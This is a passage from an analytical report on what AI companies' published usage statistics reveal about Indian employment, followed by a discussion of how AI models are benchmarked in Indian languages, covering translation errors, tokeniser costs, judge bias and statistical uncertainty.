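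The lack of a formal guarantee is also a practical weakness. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that layered safeguards without one can still leak personal facts, and it names Urania as a system that does provide one.

### Larger and stratified samples

The simplest way to restore a deleted category is to use a bigger sample. In a sample of a million conversations instead of 100,000, 70,000 would come from India and about 140 of those would involve crop advice, well above the threshold. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a million would cost about $490. Matching conversations to O*NET takes extra steps, but a large AI company could afford samples many times that size.

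A larger sample alone adds little detail about the smallest countries. Anthropic's February 2026 sample had a million conversations, but only 74 came from Andorra. To publish a task that makes up 1% of Andorran conversations, the company would need about 1,500 conversations from Andorra, which would require a worldwide sample of roughly 20 million.

A stratified sample needs fewer conversations overall to cover countries with few users. The company divides conversations by country and draws a set number from each, say 50,000 from India and 50,000 from Kenya, regardless of how many users each has. If crop advice made up 0.2% of use in both countries, each sample would contain about 100 conversations about it. To calculate worldwide shares, analysts would then weight each country by its share of total use, since Kenya would otherwise count as much as India.

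Stratifying has limits too. If people in a country had only 3,000 conversations in a month, the company cannot sample 50,000 from that month and would have to pool several months. Sampling most of a small country's conversations also weakens the protection that sampling provides, because an attacker can be fairly sure that a particular person is in the data.

Another option is to merge categories, so a table might show "farming" where it could not safely show "crop disease". Anthropic's June 2026 report similarly combined occupations that had few survey responses with others of similar exposure to AI. A ministry planning advice lines for farmers would lose useful detail but would still learn that farmers were asking questions.

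### American jobs, internet addresses and missing businesses

O*NET describes the American labour market, and Handa and colleagues acknowledged that it may overlook significant occupations and tasks elsewhere. India's village health workers, for example, combine basic care, record-keeping and door-to-door persuasion, a combination with no exact American counterpart. The model will assign their questions to whichever American task seems closest. Indian officials must then convert the results to India's National Classification of Occupations before comparing them with employment figures. O*NET's list is also static, so it cannot show new work created by AI.

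A task label does not reveal the user's job, so task figures can't be read as counts of people in each occupation. Someone planning their own diet, for example, counts towards the figure for dietitians. Of the conversations that passed the first paper's screening for occupational tasks, 23% were not for work. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the difference to managers using Claude for other tasks, which seems likely.

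Location is also estimated, using the user's internet address. This usually gives the right country, but a traveller, a user of a virtual private network (VPN) or an employee whose office routes its traffic through another country can be assigned to the wrong one. The December 2024 version of Clio did not support geographic analysis, as a privacy precaution. Anthropic added geographic analysis to the Economic Index in September 2025, but left some countries out of the regional figures because its location codes did not match the international standard.

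The most serious omission for employment policy is business use. The first Economic Index paper excluded customers on Anthropic's business plans, and Chatterji and colleagues covered only consumer accounts. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also analysed traffic through its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. However, the January 2026 release gives only worldwide figures for this traffic, and they exclude companies that get Claude through another firm's cloud service.

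These gaps can change the conclusions. Yin (2026) estimated how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release in occupations with heavy AI use, applying the same method to usage data from different platforms. The choice of platform changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business data from a single company gave estimates in opposite directions. When Yin adjusted the usage data to match the mix of jobs in the US workforce, the estimates shrank by 42% to 93%.

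The exclusion of business accounts is a particular concern for India. If a programmer at Infosys or Tata Consultancy Services uses Claude through an employer's business account, that work does not appear in India's figures. The programmer's use of a personal account, for example to plan a holiday, might.

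## What the companies have published about usage, and what it shows about jobs

At least three of the eleven known signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft) regularly publish usage statistics. All three had released figures before 19 February 2026, so the commitments could have prompted only what the companies have added since then.

### Before and after the announcement

Anthropic's Economic Index was a year old when the company joined the commitments. The fourth report, in January 2026, used about a million conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025. Anthropic analysed the 58,098 Indian conversations in a country brief, which it released on the sidelines of the summit, according to Telecom Live's *Anthropic reveals where India’s AI users are*. The next report came out on 24 March, but its sample was from 5 to 12 February, before the announcement.

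That makes the June 2026 report the first in the series to describe usage after New Delhi. In it, Anthropic began publishing monthly figures and linked a survey of about 9,700 users to records of how they use Claude. The company explained the changes by saying that Claude now does more long-running work, which chat transcripts capture poorly. It did not mention the commitments. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still carried a June date. The company had meanwhile published a narrower study of how scientists use Claude, based on 207,049 sessions, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

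OpenAI's timing hints more strongly at a link to the commitments. The company released its report on India on 20 February, the day after Vaishnaw's announcement, according to IANS's *India leads global ChatGPT use for coding, data analysis*. The report was part of the launch of Signals, a website with downloadable statistics on ChatGPT. OpenAI must have begun building the site before the announcement, and the India data stop in November 2025. But the company presumably knew what it was about to endorse, and it may have planned the launch with the commitments in mind. The launch document, by OpenAI (2026), promised quarterly updates and comparisons between countries but doesn't mention the commitments.

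OpenAI has continued to publish updates. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), published in May, covered the first quarter, and *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published in June, added growth by region and language. *From asking to doing* (2026), published on 6 August, introduced OpenAI's first country-by-country statistics on what people use ChatGPT for. The latest update, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. The August release is the most likely of these to be an effect of Commitment 1, because it gives officials in many countries figures they did not have in February. However, OpenAI had already announced most of the plan when it launched the site.

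Microsoft has published more often since the summit. It issued half-yearly figures for 2025, the last of them in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which came out in January. It switched to quarterly reports in May with *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter report followed in September, and the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 summarised its main figures in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). These reports estimate how many people use AI but do not sort their use by task. On a strict reading, they are anonymised and aggregated but not "taxonomized", so they would not satisfy Commitment 1 on their own.

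| Published in 2026 | Company | Period covered | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Microsoft | July to December 2025 | 16.3% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI |
| January, with an India brief in February | Anthropic | 13 to 20 November 2025 | India had 5.8% of Claude.ai use, second to the United States |
| 20 February | OpenAI | July 2024 to November 2025 | About 35% of Indian messages to ChatGPT were for work |
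| 24 March | Anthropic | 5 to 12 February 2026 | The ten commonest tasks made up 19% of use, down from 24% in November |
| May | Microsoft | January to March 2026 | 17.8% of working-age people used generative AI |
| 11 May | OpenAI | January to March 2026 | Haiti and the Dominican Republic each rose nine places in messages per person |
| June | Anthropic | Spring 2026 | About 35% of weekday conversations were personal, and just under 50% at weekends |
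| 30 June | OpenAI | July 2023 to June 2026 | Over half of users mainly used a language other than English |
| 6 August | OpenAI | April to June 2026 | 7.8% of messages involved images or other media |
| September | Microsoft, as reported by 凤凰网 | April to June 2026 | 18.8% of working-age people used generative AI |
| 26 October | OpenAI | July 2024 to September 2026 | Monthly shares of messages by topic and work activity |

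### How much Indians use Claude, per person

A large country can rank near the top in total use even if few of its people use AI. To correct for this, Anthropic introduced a usage-per-person index in September 2025:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

A country that uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population scores 1. In the first edition, Anthropic gave Singapore 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as India.

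India accounted for 5.8% of use in November 2025, and Bizz Buzz reports an index of 0.22. Dividing 5.8% by 0.22 gives about 26%, which must be roughly the share of the working-age population that Anthropic assigned to India. India actually has less than a fifth of the world's working-age population, so Anthropic's total probably leaves out some countries, most likely including China, where the company does not offer Claude. Measured against the whole world, India's index would be about 0.3.

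The figures from the previous autumn point to the same base. India had 7.2% of Claude use in September 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Is Now Claude's No. 2 Market and Its Most Technical*, and dividing that by India's index of 0.27 gives about 27%. Editions of the index are therefore probably comparable, but multiplying the index by a population share from a United Nations table will not reliably give India's share of use.

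In November India ranked second in total use but 101st of 116 countries per person. Business Today (2026) reported that in the February data its index was back up to 0.28, in 98th place. The sequence 0.27, 0.22, 0.28 may not reflect a real slump and recovery, since the last two figures each come from a single week. The index is also relative to worldwide use, so if Indian use of Claude doubled while worldwide use tripled, India's index would fall by a third.

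Income explains much of the difference between countries. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per person tended to have a 0.7% higher usage index, so a country twice as rich as another would typically have about 1.6 times the use per person. India's use is about what its income would predict.

Use also varies widely within India. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi together account for 52% of Indian use. Delhi alone accounts for 10.5% but has less than 2% of the country's people, so its use per person is more than five times the Indian average. A state government in Bihar would learn very little about its own workers from the national figure.

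### Two pictures of India in the same month

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on Indian usage for November 2025, and Anthropic's show a larger share of use for work. Anthropic reported that 51.3% of Indian Claude conversations were for work, 20.9% for coursework and 27.8% for personal use. Software tasks made up 45.2% of the conversations it matched to O*NET, a higher share than in any other country. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that about 35% of messages were for work. People aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of all Indian messages, compared with about a third worldwide.

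Part of the gap reflects who uses each product. Claude's Indian users are concentrated in states with big technology industries, while ChatGPT is much more popular with students. Someone who saw only Anthropic's figures might conclude that India needs retraining schemes for programmers, while someone who saw only OpenAI's might focus first on universities.

Another part comes from Anthropic counting conversations while OpenAI counts messages. Anthropic found in June that the median chat in which someone writes a blog post or article with Claude involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Anthropic would count that chat once, while OpenAI would count 13 messages from a similar one. If personal chats run longer than work chats, counting messages makes work look rarer, even when two companies have identical users.

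The two companies agree that Indians use AI heavily for programming, and because their customers and methods differ, this is one of the better-supported findings in what they have published. Indian users ask ChatGPT about coding at nearly three times the median country's rate. Coding use is heaviest in Telangana and Karnataka, the states that contain Hyderabad and Bengaluru.

Work was the main use of ChatGPT in India until early 2025, and personal use has since overtaken it. These figures are shares, so use for work could have grown even as its share fell. For example, if Indians once sent 100 messages a day, 60 of them for work, and now send 300, 105 of them for work, the work share has dropped from 60% to 35% while the number of work messages has risen by 75%. The India report gives no message counts, so readers can't tell whether use for work rose or fell.

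Another OpenAI report on India, published in April and covered by Business Today (2026), described a widening divide between early adopters in the big cities and the rest of the country. This finding is probably more useful for employment policy than India's high position in world rankings of advanced use, which depends heavily on a small group of paying customers.

### Is the gap between rich and poor countries closing?

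The three companies also seem to contradict each other about whether the Global South is catching up. OpenAI reported in August that the adoption gap was closing, while Microsoft reported in May that it was widening. Anthropic reported in March that the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, had grown from 45% to 48%.

Microsoft's figure is the easiest to interpret because it estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from anonymised data on Microsoft's own platforms and adjust for device access and phone use. The measure covers 147 economies and is not limited to Microsoft's AI products, so it avoids one weakness of the other two companies' statistics. However, in a country like India, where most people go online by phone, the result depends heavily on the adjustment.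 Our World in Data republishes the estimates in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) and warns that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 13.1% in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the North's rate was still about 1.8 times the South's (1.75 at the start and 1.78 at the end). Both rates rose by about a quarter, and the North gained more points because it started higher.

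OpenAI's claim rests partly on rankings of countries by messages per person, in which Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most places in the second quarter. Rankings cannot show that a gap has closed, because one country can rise only if another falls. OpenAI's June figures are better evidence. They show that since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries. But fast growth from a very small base can still leave a country further behind in absolute numbers. Microsoft's estimates measure more directly how many people use AI at all, which matters most to a ministry in the Global South. By those estimates, the South is gaining users at about the same relative pace as the North.

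Microsoft also links rapid growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan partly to models' better command of Asian languages, which is relevant to Commitment 2. In South Korea the share of users rose from 30.7% to 37.1% between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Other things changed at the same time, including new image features and national policies, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from better language ability.

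### From a task to a job

These statistics count tasks and users, not people hired or dismissed, so they are weak evidence of how AI affects employment.

If ten support staff at a firm in Chennai began drafting replies to customers with a chatbot, the usage tables would show more conversations about answering customers' questions. The task figures could look the same whether the firm used the time saved to take on more clients, gave its staff other work, left two posts empty when people quit, or dismissed three people.

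Jobs that firms leave unfilled are the hardest for usage data to detect, because a graduate who was never hired has no work conversations to count. Dismissals can even move the figures in the wrong direction, because a worker who loses a job stops asking a chatbot for help with it. If the firm then automates the whole process through Anthropic's API, the task disappears from the consumer figures.

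Something similar is already happening with software. Anthropic reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in its API traffic. The company thinks this shift may signal faster change in the jobs concerned. Given India's IT industry, it would be a serious mistake for its officials to look only at the consumer figures, which showed programming declining as a use of AI just as companies were building it more deeply into their operations.

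In the March report, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs, meaning occupations in the O*NET list. An occupation with 20 listed tasks counts once five of them have appeared in Anthropic's data, regardless of who was doing them or how little of the occupation's total work they represent. The figure therefore does not show that half of all workers have handed over a quarter of their work, or that half of all jobs are at risk.

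Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation is the closest thing to a sign that AI is replacing workers. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands Claude a task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document", and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. Anthropic also rates how much decision-making users leave to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. India scored 3.60, above the world average of 3.38. In the India brief, Anthropic concluded that this autonomy "appears to be serving Indian users well".

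The data don't support that conclusion, because the brief did not track anyone's pay or employment. The same score could equally worry a junior programmer in Pune, because if she can hand over a task with one instruction, her employer or an American client could do so without her. Anthropic sells the product in question, and its brief also recommends investing in AI and AI skills. Its measurements are still useful, but its policy advice warrants the same caution as any supplier's.

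### What workers themselves report

To supplement its usage logs, Anthropic surveyed Claude users in spring 2026 about what they expected to happen to their jobs over the next 12 months. Ten per cent thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their jobs, slightly below the rate at which Americans lose jobs in an ordinary year. Of that group, 38% named AI as a reason, or about 4% of all respondents. Respondents were much more pessimistic about junior staff, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job at more than 60%.

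Two findings bear directly on India. Respondents in high-income countries estimated that AI could already do less of their work than respondents elsewhere did, by about 10 percentage points, and people in lower-income countries were more worried about job losses. This runs against the common view that rich countries are more exposed because they have more office work. Anthropic suggests that AI may be able to replace more of what workers in poorer countries do each day, even when the job title is the same.

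People who used Claude in the most automated way were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This pattern held when Anthropic allowed for how long people had been using Claude, but the company accepts that it can't rule out another explanation, which is that people who are already enthusiastic may delegate more work to it. The survey also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so it would have missed people who lost a job and stopped using Claude.

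### Fifteen times faster, or 2% of working hours

Anthropic estimates that Indian users take 14.8 minutes with Claude to finish tasks that would take 3.8 hours without AI. That is about 15 times as fast, compared with 12 times worldwide. If a labour ministry applied the Indian figure to a whole occupation, it would predict that one worker could soon replace fifteen.

Independent surveys suggest a far smaller effect. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports on nationally representative surveys in the United States. In August 2026, 40.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for work. Employed respondents as a whole, including those who didn't use it, spent 5.3% of their working hours using it, and it saved 2.1% of working hours. So for every 100 hours worked, 5.3 hours with AI replaced about 7.4 hours without it, which means people worked roughly 1.4 times as fast while using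 it.

The two estimates measure different things. One relies on Claude's judgment of how long a task would have taken, and covers only tasks that people chose to bring to it. It doesn't account for the time users spend checking answers, or for answers they throw away. The survey includes that wasted time, but it relies on workers' memory and covers only Americans. Even so, a saving of about 2% is a much better starting point for thinking about employment across an economy. It equals the hours of 21 people in a workforce of 1,000, spread in small amounts over hundreds of jobs.

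### What employment records add

Employment records show whether employers have more or fewer workers, which usage statistics do not. Microsoft used such records to discuss programmers' jobs. In the first quarter of 2026, developers around the world uploaded code to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, 78% more often than a year earlier. US employment of software developers also rose. Official statistics showed about 2.2 million employed in 2025, a record and 8.5% more than the year before, and the number in March 2026 was about 4% higher than in March 2025.

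Microsoft explains this through demand. If AI makes software cheaper to produce, customers may order more of it. Suppose a company does 100 projects a year at 1,000 hours each, and AI cuts the time per project to 800 hours. If orders stay the same, the company needs a fifth fewer hours. If the lower price brings in 25 more projects, it needs as many hours as before, and with more than that it would have to hire. Whether AI reduces jobs at that company therefore depends on how much more its customers order, which chatbot logs don't record.

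The employment figures are, as Microsoft says, consistent with this account, but they can't confirm it. Developer employment might have grown even faster without AI. The total also doesn't show who got the jobs, since companies could hire experienced engineers while taking on fewer graduates. Growth slowed from 8.5% in 2025 to about 4% by March 2026, though the first figure compares whole years and the second compares single months. The count of code uploads is also worldwide, while the employment figures cover only the US. If US firms used AI to bring work home from Bengaluru, American employment could rise while Indian employment fell, and the upload count would not show the shift.

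India's Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which manages retirement savings for workers in the formal economy, publishes monthly counts of people joining and leaving, including the ages of new members. A fall in new members under 25 would be an early warning about jobs that no usage report could provide. The fund doesn't cover informal workers, who are most of India's workforce, or record what tasks people do.

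Usage statistics and payroll records are most useful together. Usage statistics can identify the occupations where people rely on AI most, and payroll records can then show whether hiring in those occupations has diverged from hiring elsewhere. Interest rates or a slump in foreign orders could cause the same difference, so economists would need to compare similar firms over several years. They would also need to repeat the calculation with data from more than one AI company, as Yin did.

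### Combining the companies' figures

Outsiders can already combine some of the companies' data themselves. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Download data and methodology*, release the Signals data under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt them with credit. Microsoft's dataset is also public. Anthropic acknowledges that data on real-world use are held by "a handful of labs" and, after its pilot with three outside groups, has invited other researchers to register their interest. These arrangements are separate, and they don't remove the differences in how the companies measure use.

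Task categories may be the easier part to standardise. Since O*NET links each task to broader activities, an analyst could convert Anthropic's figures into OpenAI's coarser categories, but not the reverse. Both sets of figures would still need to use the same unit, either conversations or messages, and cover the same months.

A combined figure also requires each company's traffic volume. In November 2025, work accounted for 51.3% of Claude use in India and about 35% of ChatGPT use, though the two shares are measured in different units. Ignoring that difference, the joint share would be 35.8% if Claude accounted for 5% of the two companies' combined traffic, and 38.3% if it accounted for 20%. Companies tend to keep such volumes private because competitors and investors want them. An organisation that all the signatories trusted could collect the volumes in confidence and publish only the combined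 result.

The result would describe India well only if Google and Meta took part, because many Indians use AI inside a search page or a messaging app and never open ChatGPT or Claude. Nor can anyone tell from the companies' logs whether the student who asks ChatGPT about an exam also writes code with Claude. A household survey that asked people which AI products they use would help with this.

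## How an AI model is tested in under-represented languages and local settings

Usage figures show how often people use a chatbot but not how good its answers are. Judging the answers requires tests of the kind Commitment 2 calls for. These tests are harder to build than they look, and a careless one can make a model seem better or worse than it is.

### Why a model does worse in some languages

Language models learn from text, and developers have far more of it in English than in any other language. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) compares two public collections of web text. The English collection has over 14 trillion words, while the multilingual one has 11.17 billion words of Hindi, or about one for every 1,250 in English.

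A model can carry some knowledge across languages. If it learned how vaccines work from English pages, it can often explain them in Hindi. NVIDIA, the chip company, and AI4Bharat, an Indian language-technology lab, built on this by translating English documents into all 22 of India's official languages. Training on the translations improved models' knowledge and reasoning in Indian languages. But translation can't supply facts missing from the English originals, such as the rules of a state crop scheme that nobody has described in English.

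The way software prepares text for a model also puts some languages at a disadvantage. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces, or tokens. Developers usually build tokenisers from mostly English text, so a common English word may be a single token while an Odia word breaks into many. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports token counts for 2,009 sentences that professional translators had put into Indian languages. The table gives some of these counts as multiples of the English count.

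| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Companies that buy access to a model pay by the token. At November 2026 prices, Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer-support bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 102,800 in Marathi and 283,600 in Odia. Models can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so one that can handle 100 pages of English can handle only about 20 pages of Odia. Prices vary even more between suppliers. The same bot would cost about 5,100 rupees in Odia on Sarvam's 105B model, less than a tenth of what GPT-4o costs in English.

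It is less clear that splitting words into more tokens makes answers worse. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) compared 18 Indian languages and found that models were less accurate in those that needed more tokens, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.72. However, these languages also tend to have little training text, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

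Many Indians also switch between languages in the middle of a sentence, or type Hindi in Latin letters. A customer might write "mera order kab aayega, tracking update nahi ho raha", using the English words "order", "tracking" and "update" in a Hindi sentence. The evidence on how well models handle this blend, known as Hinglish, is mixed. In the IndicKLAR tests, average accuracy on mixed-language questions was within about 0.05 of that for English on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy on questions in native scripts was as much as 0.50 lower than for English. But *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested 17 models on instructions in Latin letters and found that they did steadily worse as mixing increased.

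The two results can both be right because IndicKLAR compared mixed text with native script, while Indi-RomCoM compared different degrees of mixing. A third comparison, *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), suggests that Hindi itself was the main difficulty for older models. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, avoided invented content in 86.4% of its answers in English, but only 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish.

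A good score in formal Hindi does not guarantee a good score in the Hindi that people type on their phones. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, recommends native scripts over Latin letters. That is sensible advice for developers, but their customers will not have read it and may type Hindi in Latin letters.

### Choosing the languages and the questions

A tester first has to decide which languages and uses to cover. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) draws on Indian exam papers, while OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents questions written by Indian experts. These two benchmarks, among the best-known Indian ones, cover English and the same ten official Indian languages, and IndQA adds Hinglish. Both leave out the other twelve official languages, including Urdu, Assamese, Maithili and Santali. Tests are easier to build in languages with plenty of exam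 papers and available experts, but the languages with the least training text then also get the fewest tests, and the largest gaps in performance may go unmeasured.

The tester can then translate an existing test or write a new one. Translation is cheaper, and the model gets the same questions in every language. Testers usually translate Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), an English test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and elementary mathematics.

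A fluent translation can still make a test question unanswerable or change its correct answer. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat give the example of a science question with the answer choices R, rr, Rr and RR. In genetics, a capital letter stands for the dominant form of a gene and a small letter for the recessive form, so RR, Rr and rr mean different things. Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi, has no capital letters. If a translator writes the symbols in Devanagari, those three choices become the same pair of characters, and even someone who understands genetics could not pick the right one. If a question uses "except" to ask which of four statements scientists do not accept, losing that word in translation changes the correct answer.

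Even a perfectly translated test question keeps its original setting. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of 2,850 MMLU questions labelled by reviewers required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. One MMLU question asks about *Marbury v. Madison*, a US Supreme Court case from 1803. Verma and colleagues compare it with a MILU question about an education decision the Maharashtra government made in November 2001. Translating the American question into Marathi fairly tests whether a model knows US law as well in Marathi as in English, but the result is of little use to a school in Nagpur.

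Locally written questions avoid that problem but make it harder to compare languages. If the Tamil questions are about temples in Tamil Nadu and the Punjabi ones are about Sikh history, a higher score in Tamil may mean only that the Tamil questions were easier. For this reason, OpenAI warns against using IndQA to rank languages.

Local sources also contain mistakes. MILU's questions come from more than 1,500 Indian exams, mostly through websites that publish past papers. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited the benchmark in 2026, they removed 3,567 questions and repaired 751. Some referred to a missing chart, and others offered choices such as "statements 1 and 3" without including the statements. The material is also more local in some languages than in others. About a quarter of MILU's questions are machine translations from its English set, but the share is under 1% in Hindi and 83% in Punjabi.

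A tester can also adapt a question to local life without changing the task, such as by changing a sum about dollars and bagels into one about rupees and samosas. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties, instead has two parts. One part contains translated questions that depend little on culture, so that testers can compare languages. Researchers wrote the questions in the other part in their own languages, and more than half of these mention local foods, customs or traditions. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries took part. In the translated part, a model's scores in its best and worst languages differed by as much as 68 percentage points.

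### Having speakers check the questions

Testers increasingly use one AI model to translate a benchmark and another to check the result. This is fast but misses many errors. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's checking model accepted 89.8% of translated questions on the first pass and sent the rest for correction. Native speakers then reviewed a random fifth of the questions that had passed and judged 26.9% of them invalid. Results varied widely by language, with speakers accepting 95.9% of the Nepali questions but only 46.6% of the Tamil ones.

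The researchers corrected the faults that the speakers found. Some were minor, such as a technical term left in English, while others were outright mistranslations. But no speaker read the other four-fifths of the accepted questions, and a similar share of those are probably faulty.

Singh and colleagues relied more on people, though not equally in every language. Professional translators corrected machine translations in four languages, including Hindi, and volunteers did so in eleven others, including Telugu. The researchers took professional translations for ten more, including Bengali and Yoruba, from an earlier OpenAI dataset. The remaining sixteen languages have only machine translation. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the questions they looked at. A language counted as translated by the community once people had translated or corrected 50 questions, so most of the roughly 14,000 Telugu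 questions may still be unedited Google Translate output.

### Marking the answers

The simplest way to mark answers is to compare them with a key. MILU and Global MMLU do this with multiple-choice questions, which makes scoring cheap and consistent. However, random guessing among four options scores about 25%, and choosing the right option does not show that a model can write a clear letter to a landlord in Marathi.

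Programs that check written answers can fail without anyone noticing. In IndicIFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions in Indian languages, a program that counted letters replaced those from Indian scripts with random Latin ones and still produced a plausible score. In 2,171 other cases, the scoring software never checked the instruction. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found both faults by reading the code.

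Human raters can judge qualities that an answer key cannot cover, such as whether a reply is rude or whether local people would use a remedy. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. To save money, many testers have a second AI model mark the replies.

IndQA combines the two approaches. For each question, an expert writes a list of criteria and assigns points to each. A judging model then decides which criteria the answer meets. If a question about a wedding custom has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and last scores 70%. This method is safer than asking the judging model for a mark out of ten, because the expert makes the cultural judgement and the model has a narrower task.

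A judging model may also favour answers from models in its own family. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 to mark factual answers in ten languages, and the models tested included Google's newer Gemma 4. Gemma 4 scored between 56.9% and 66.9% depending on the language, compared with 33.2% to 48.7% for a Sarvam model of similar size. In NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's tests on the corrected version of MILU, which has an answer key, Gemma 4 scored 87.6% and the same Sarvam model scored 74.7%. So Gemma 4's lead is real, though using Gemma 3 as the judge may have inflated it.

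### What recent models score

| Benchmark | Questions | Marking | Scores and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 79,617 exam questions in 11 languages | Answer key | GPT-4o 74.7% (2024). On the corrected MILU-1.5 (2026): Nemotron-3.5-Super 90.1%, Gemma 4 31B 87.6%, Sarvam-105B 84.4% |
| IndQA | 2,278 expert-written questions in 12 languages, counting Hinglish | Judging model with expert criteria | GPT-5 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, Grok 4 28.5% (November 2025) |
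| Global MMLU | About 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages | Answer key | Claude Fable 5.2 in Hindi: 99.4% of its English score (2026) |

The IndQA scores come from Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site. The MILU-1.5 scores come from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, whose comparison ranks NVIDIA's own Nemotron model first. Correcting MILU raised the scores of three models by 1.4 to 1.6 points, so only a small part of the improvement since 2024 comes from cleaner questions. All ten models in the 2026 comparison still scored higher in English than they did on average in Indian languages.

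The best commercial models now do almost as well on translated exams as on the English versions. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90.1% of MMLU questions correctly in English, 80.5% in Hindi and 58.5% in Yoruba, a West African language. Its Hindi score was therefore 89% of its English score, and its Yoruba score was 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% of its English score in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba.

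Smaller, cheaper models fall further below their English scores in other languages. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6% of its English score in Hindi and 87.0% in Yoruba. A health ministry on a tight budget is more likely to choose Haiku than the flagship model, Fable, so Fable's scores may be a poor guide to how well the system will work for the ministry's patients.

Anthropic has also changed how it produces these figures. In June 2026 it used OpenAI's professional translations of MMLU, and its best figure for Yoruba was 80.3%. By November it had switched to Global MMLU and ran its models at their highest effort setting. Global MMLU took its Yoruba questions from the same professional translations, so the change of test probably explains little of the rise to 98.5%. Better models and different settings could both have contributed, but the published table doesn't separate their effects.

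A near-perfect score on a translated exam is weak evidence of local knowledge. *Hindi Language*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-5 a score of 91 on Global MMLU Lite, a shorter version of Global MMLU with 400 questions per language. On IndQA, OpenAI's test of knowledge about Indian culture, GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi. Both scores are legitimate, but the 45% doesn't measure how much of Indian culture GPT-5 knows, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own leading models had failed. This filter made the test harder for every model and possibly hardest for OpenAI's.

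The ranking of models can also change. Among 14 models from 2024, Singh and colleagues found an average of 5.7 changes of rank per language when they counted only culturally sensitive questions, and 3.4 when they counted only the others. They therefore recommend reporting results for the two groups separately. Anthropic's table has one combined figure per language. A separate figure for culturally sensitive questions would still have limited value in India, because most of those questions in MMLU are about the West.

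### When six points mean nothing

Any benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so luck affects the score. Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly in Hindi and 64% of 200 different questions in Marathi. The usual measure of luck is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the one that an endless supply of similar questions would give. For a share p of correct answers to n questions, it is:

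SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of 3.2 percentage points for Hindi and 3.4 for Marathi. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.7 points, so the six-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors. If the model were equally good in both languages, a gap at least that large would still appear in about one test in five, so this result is not good evidence that the model is better in one language than the other.

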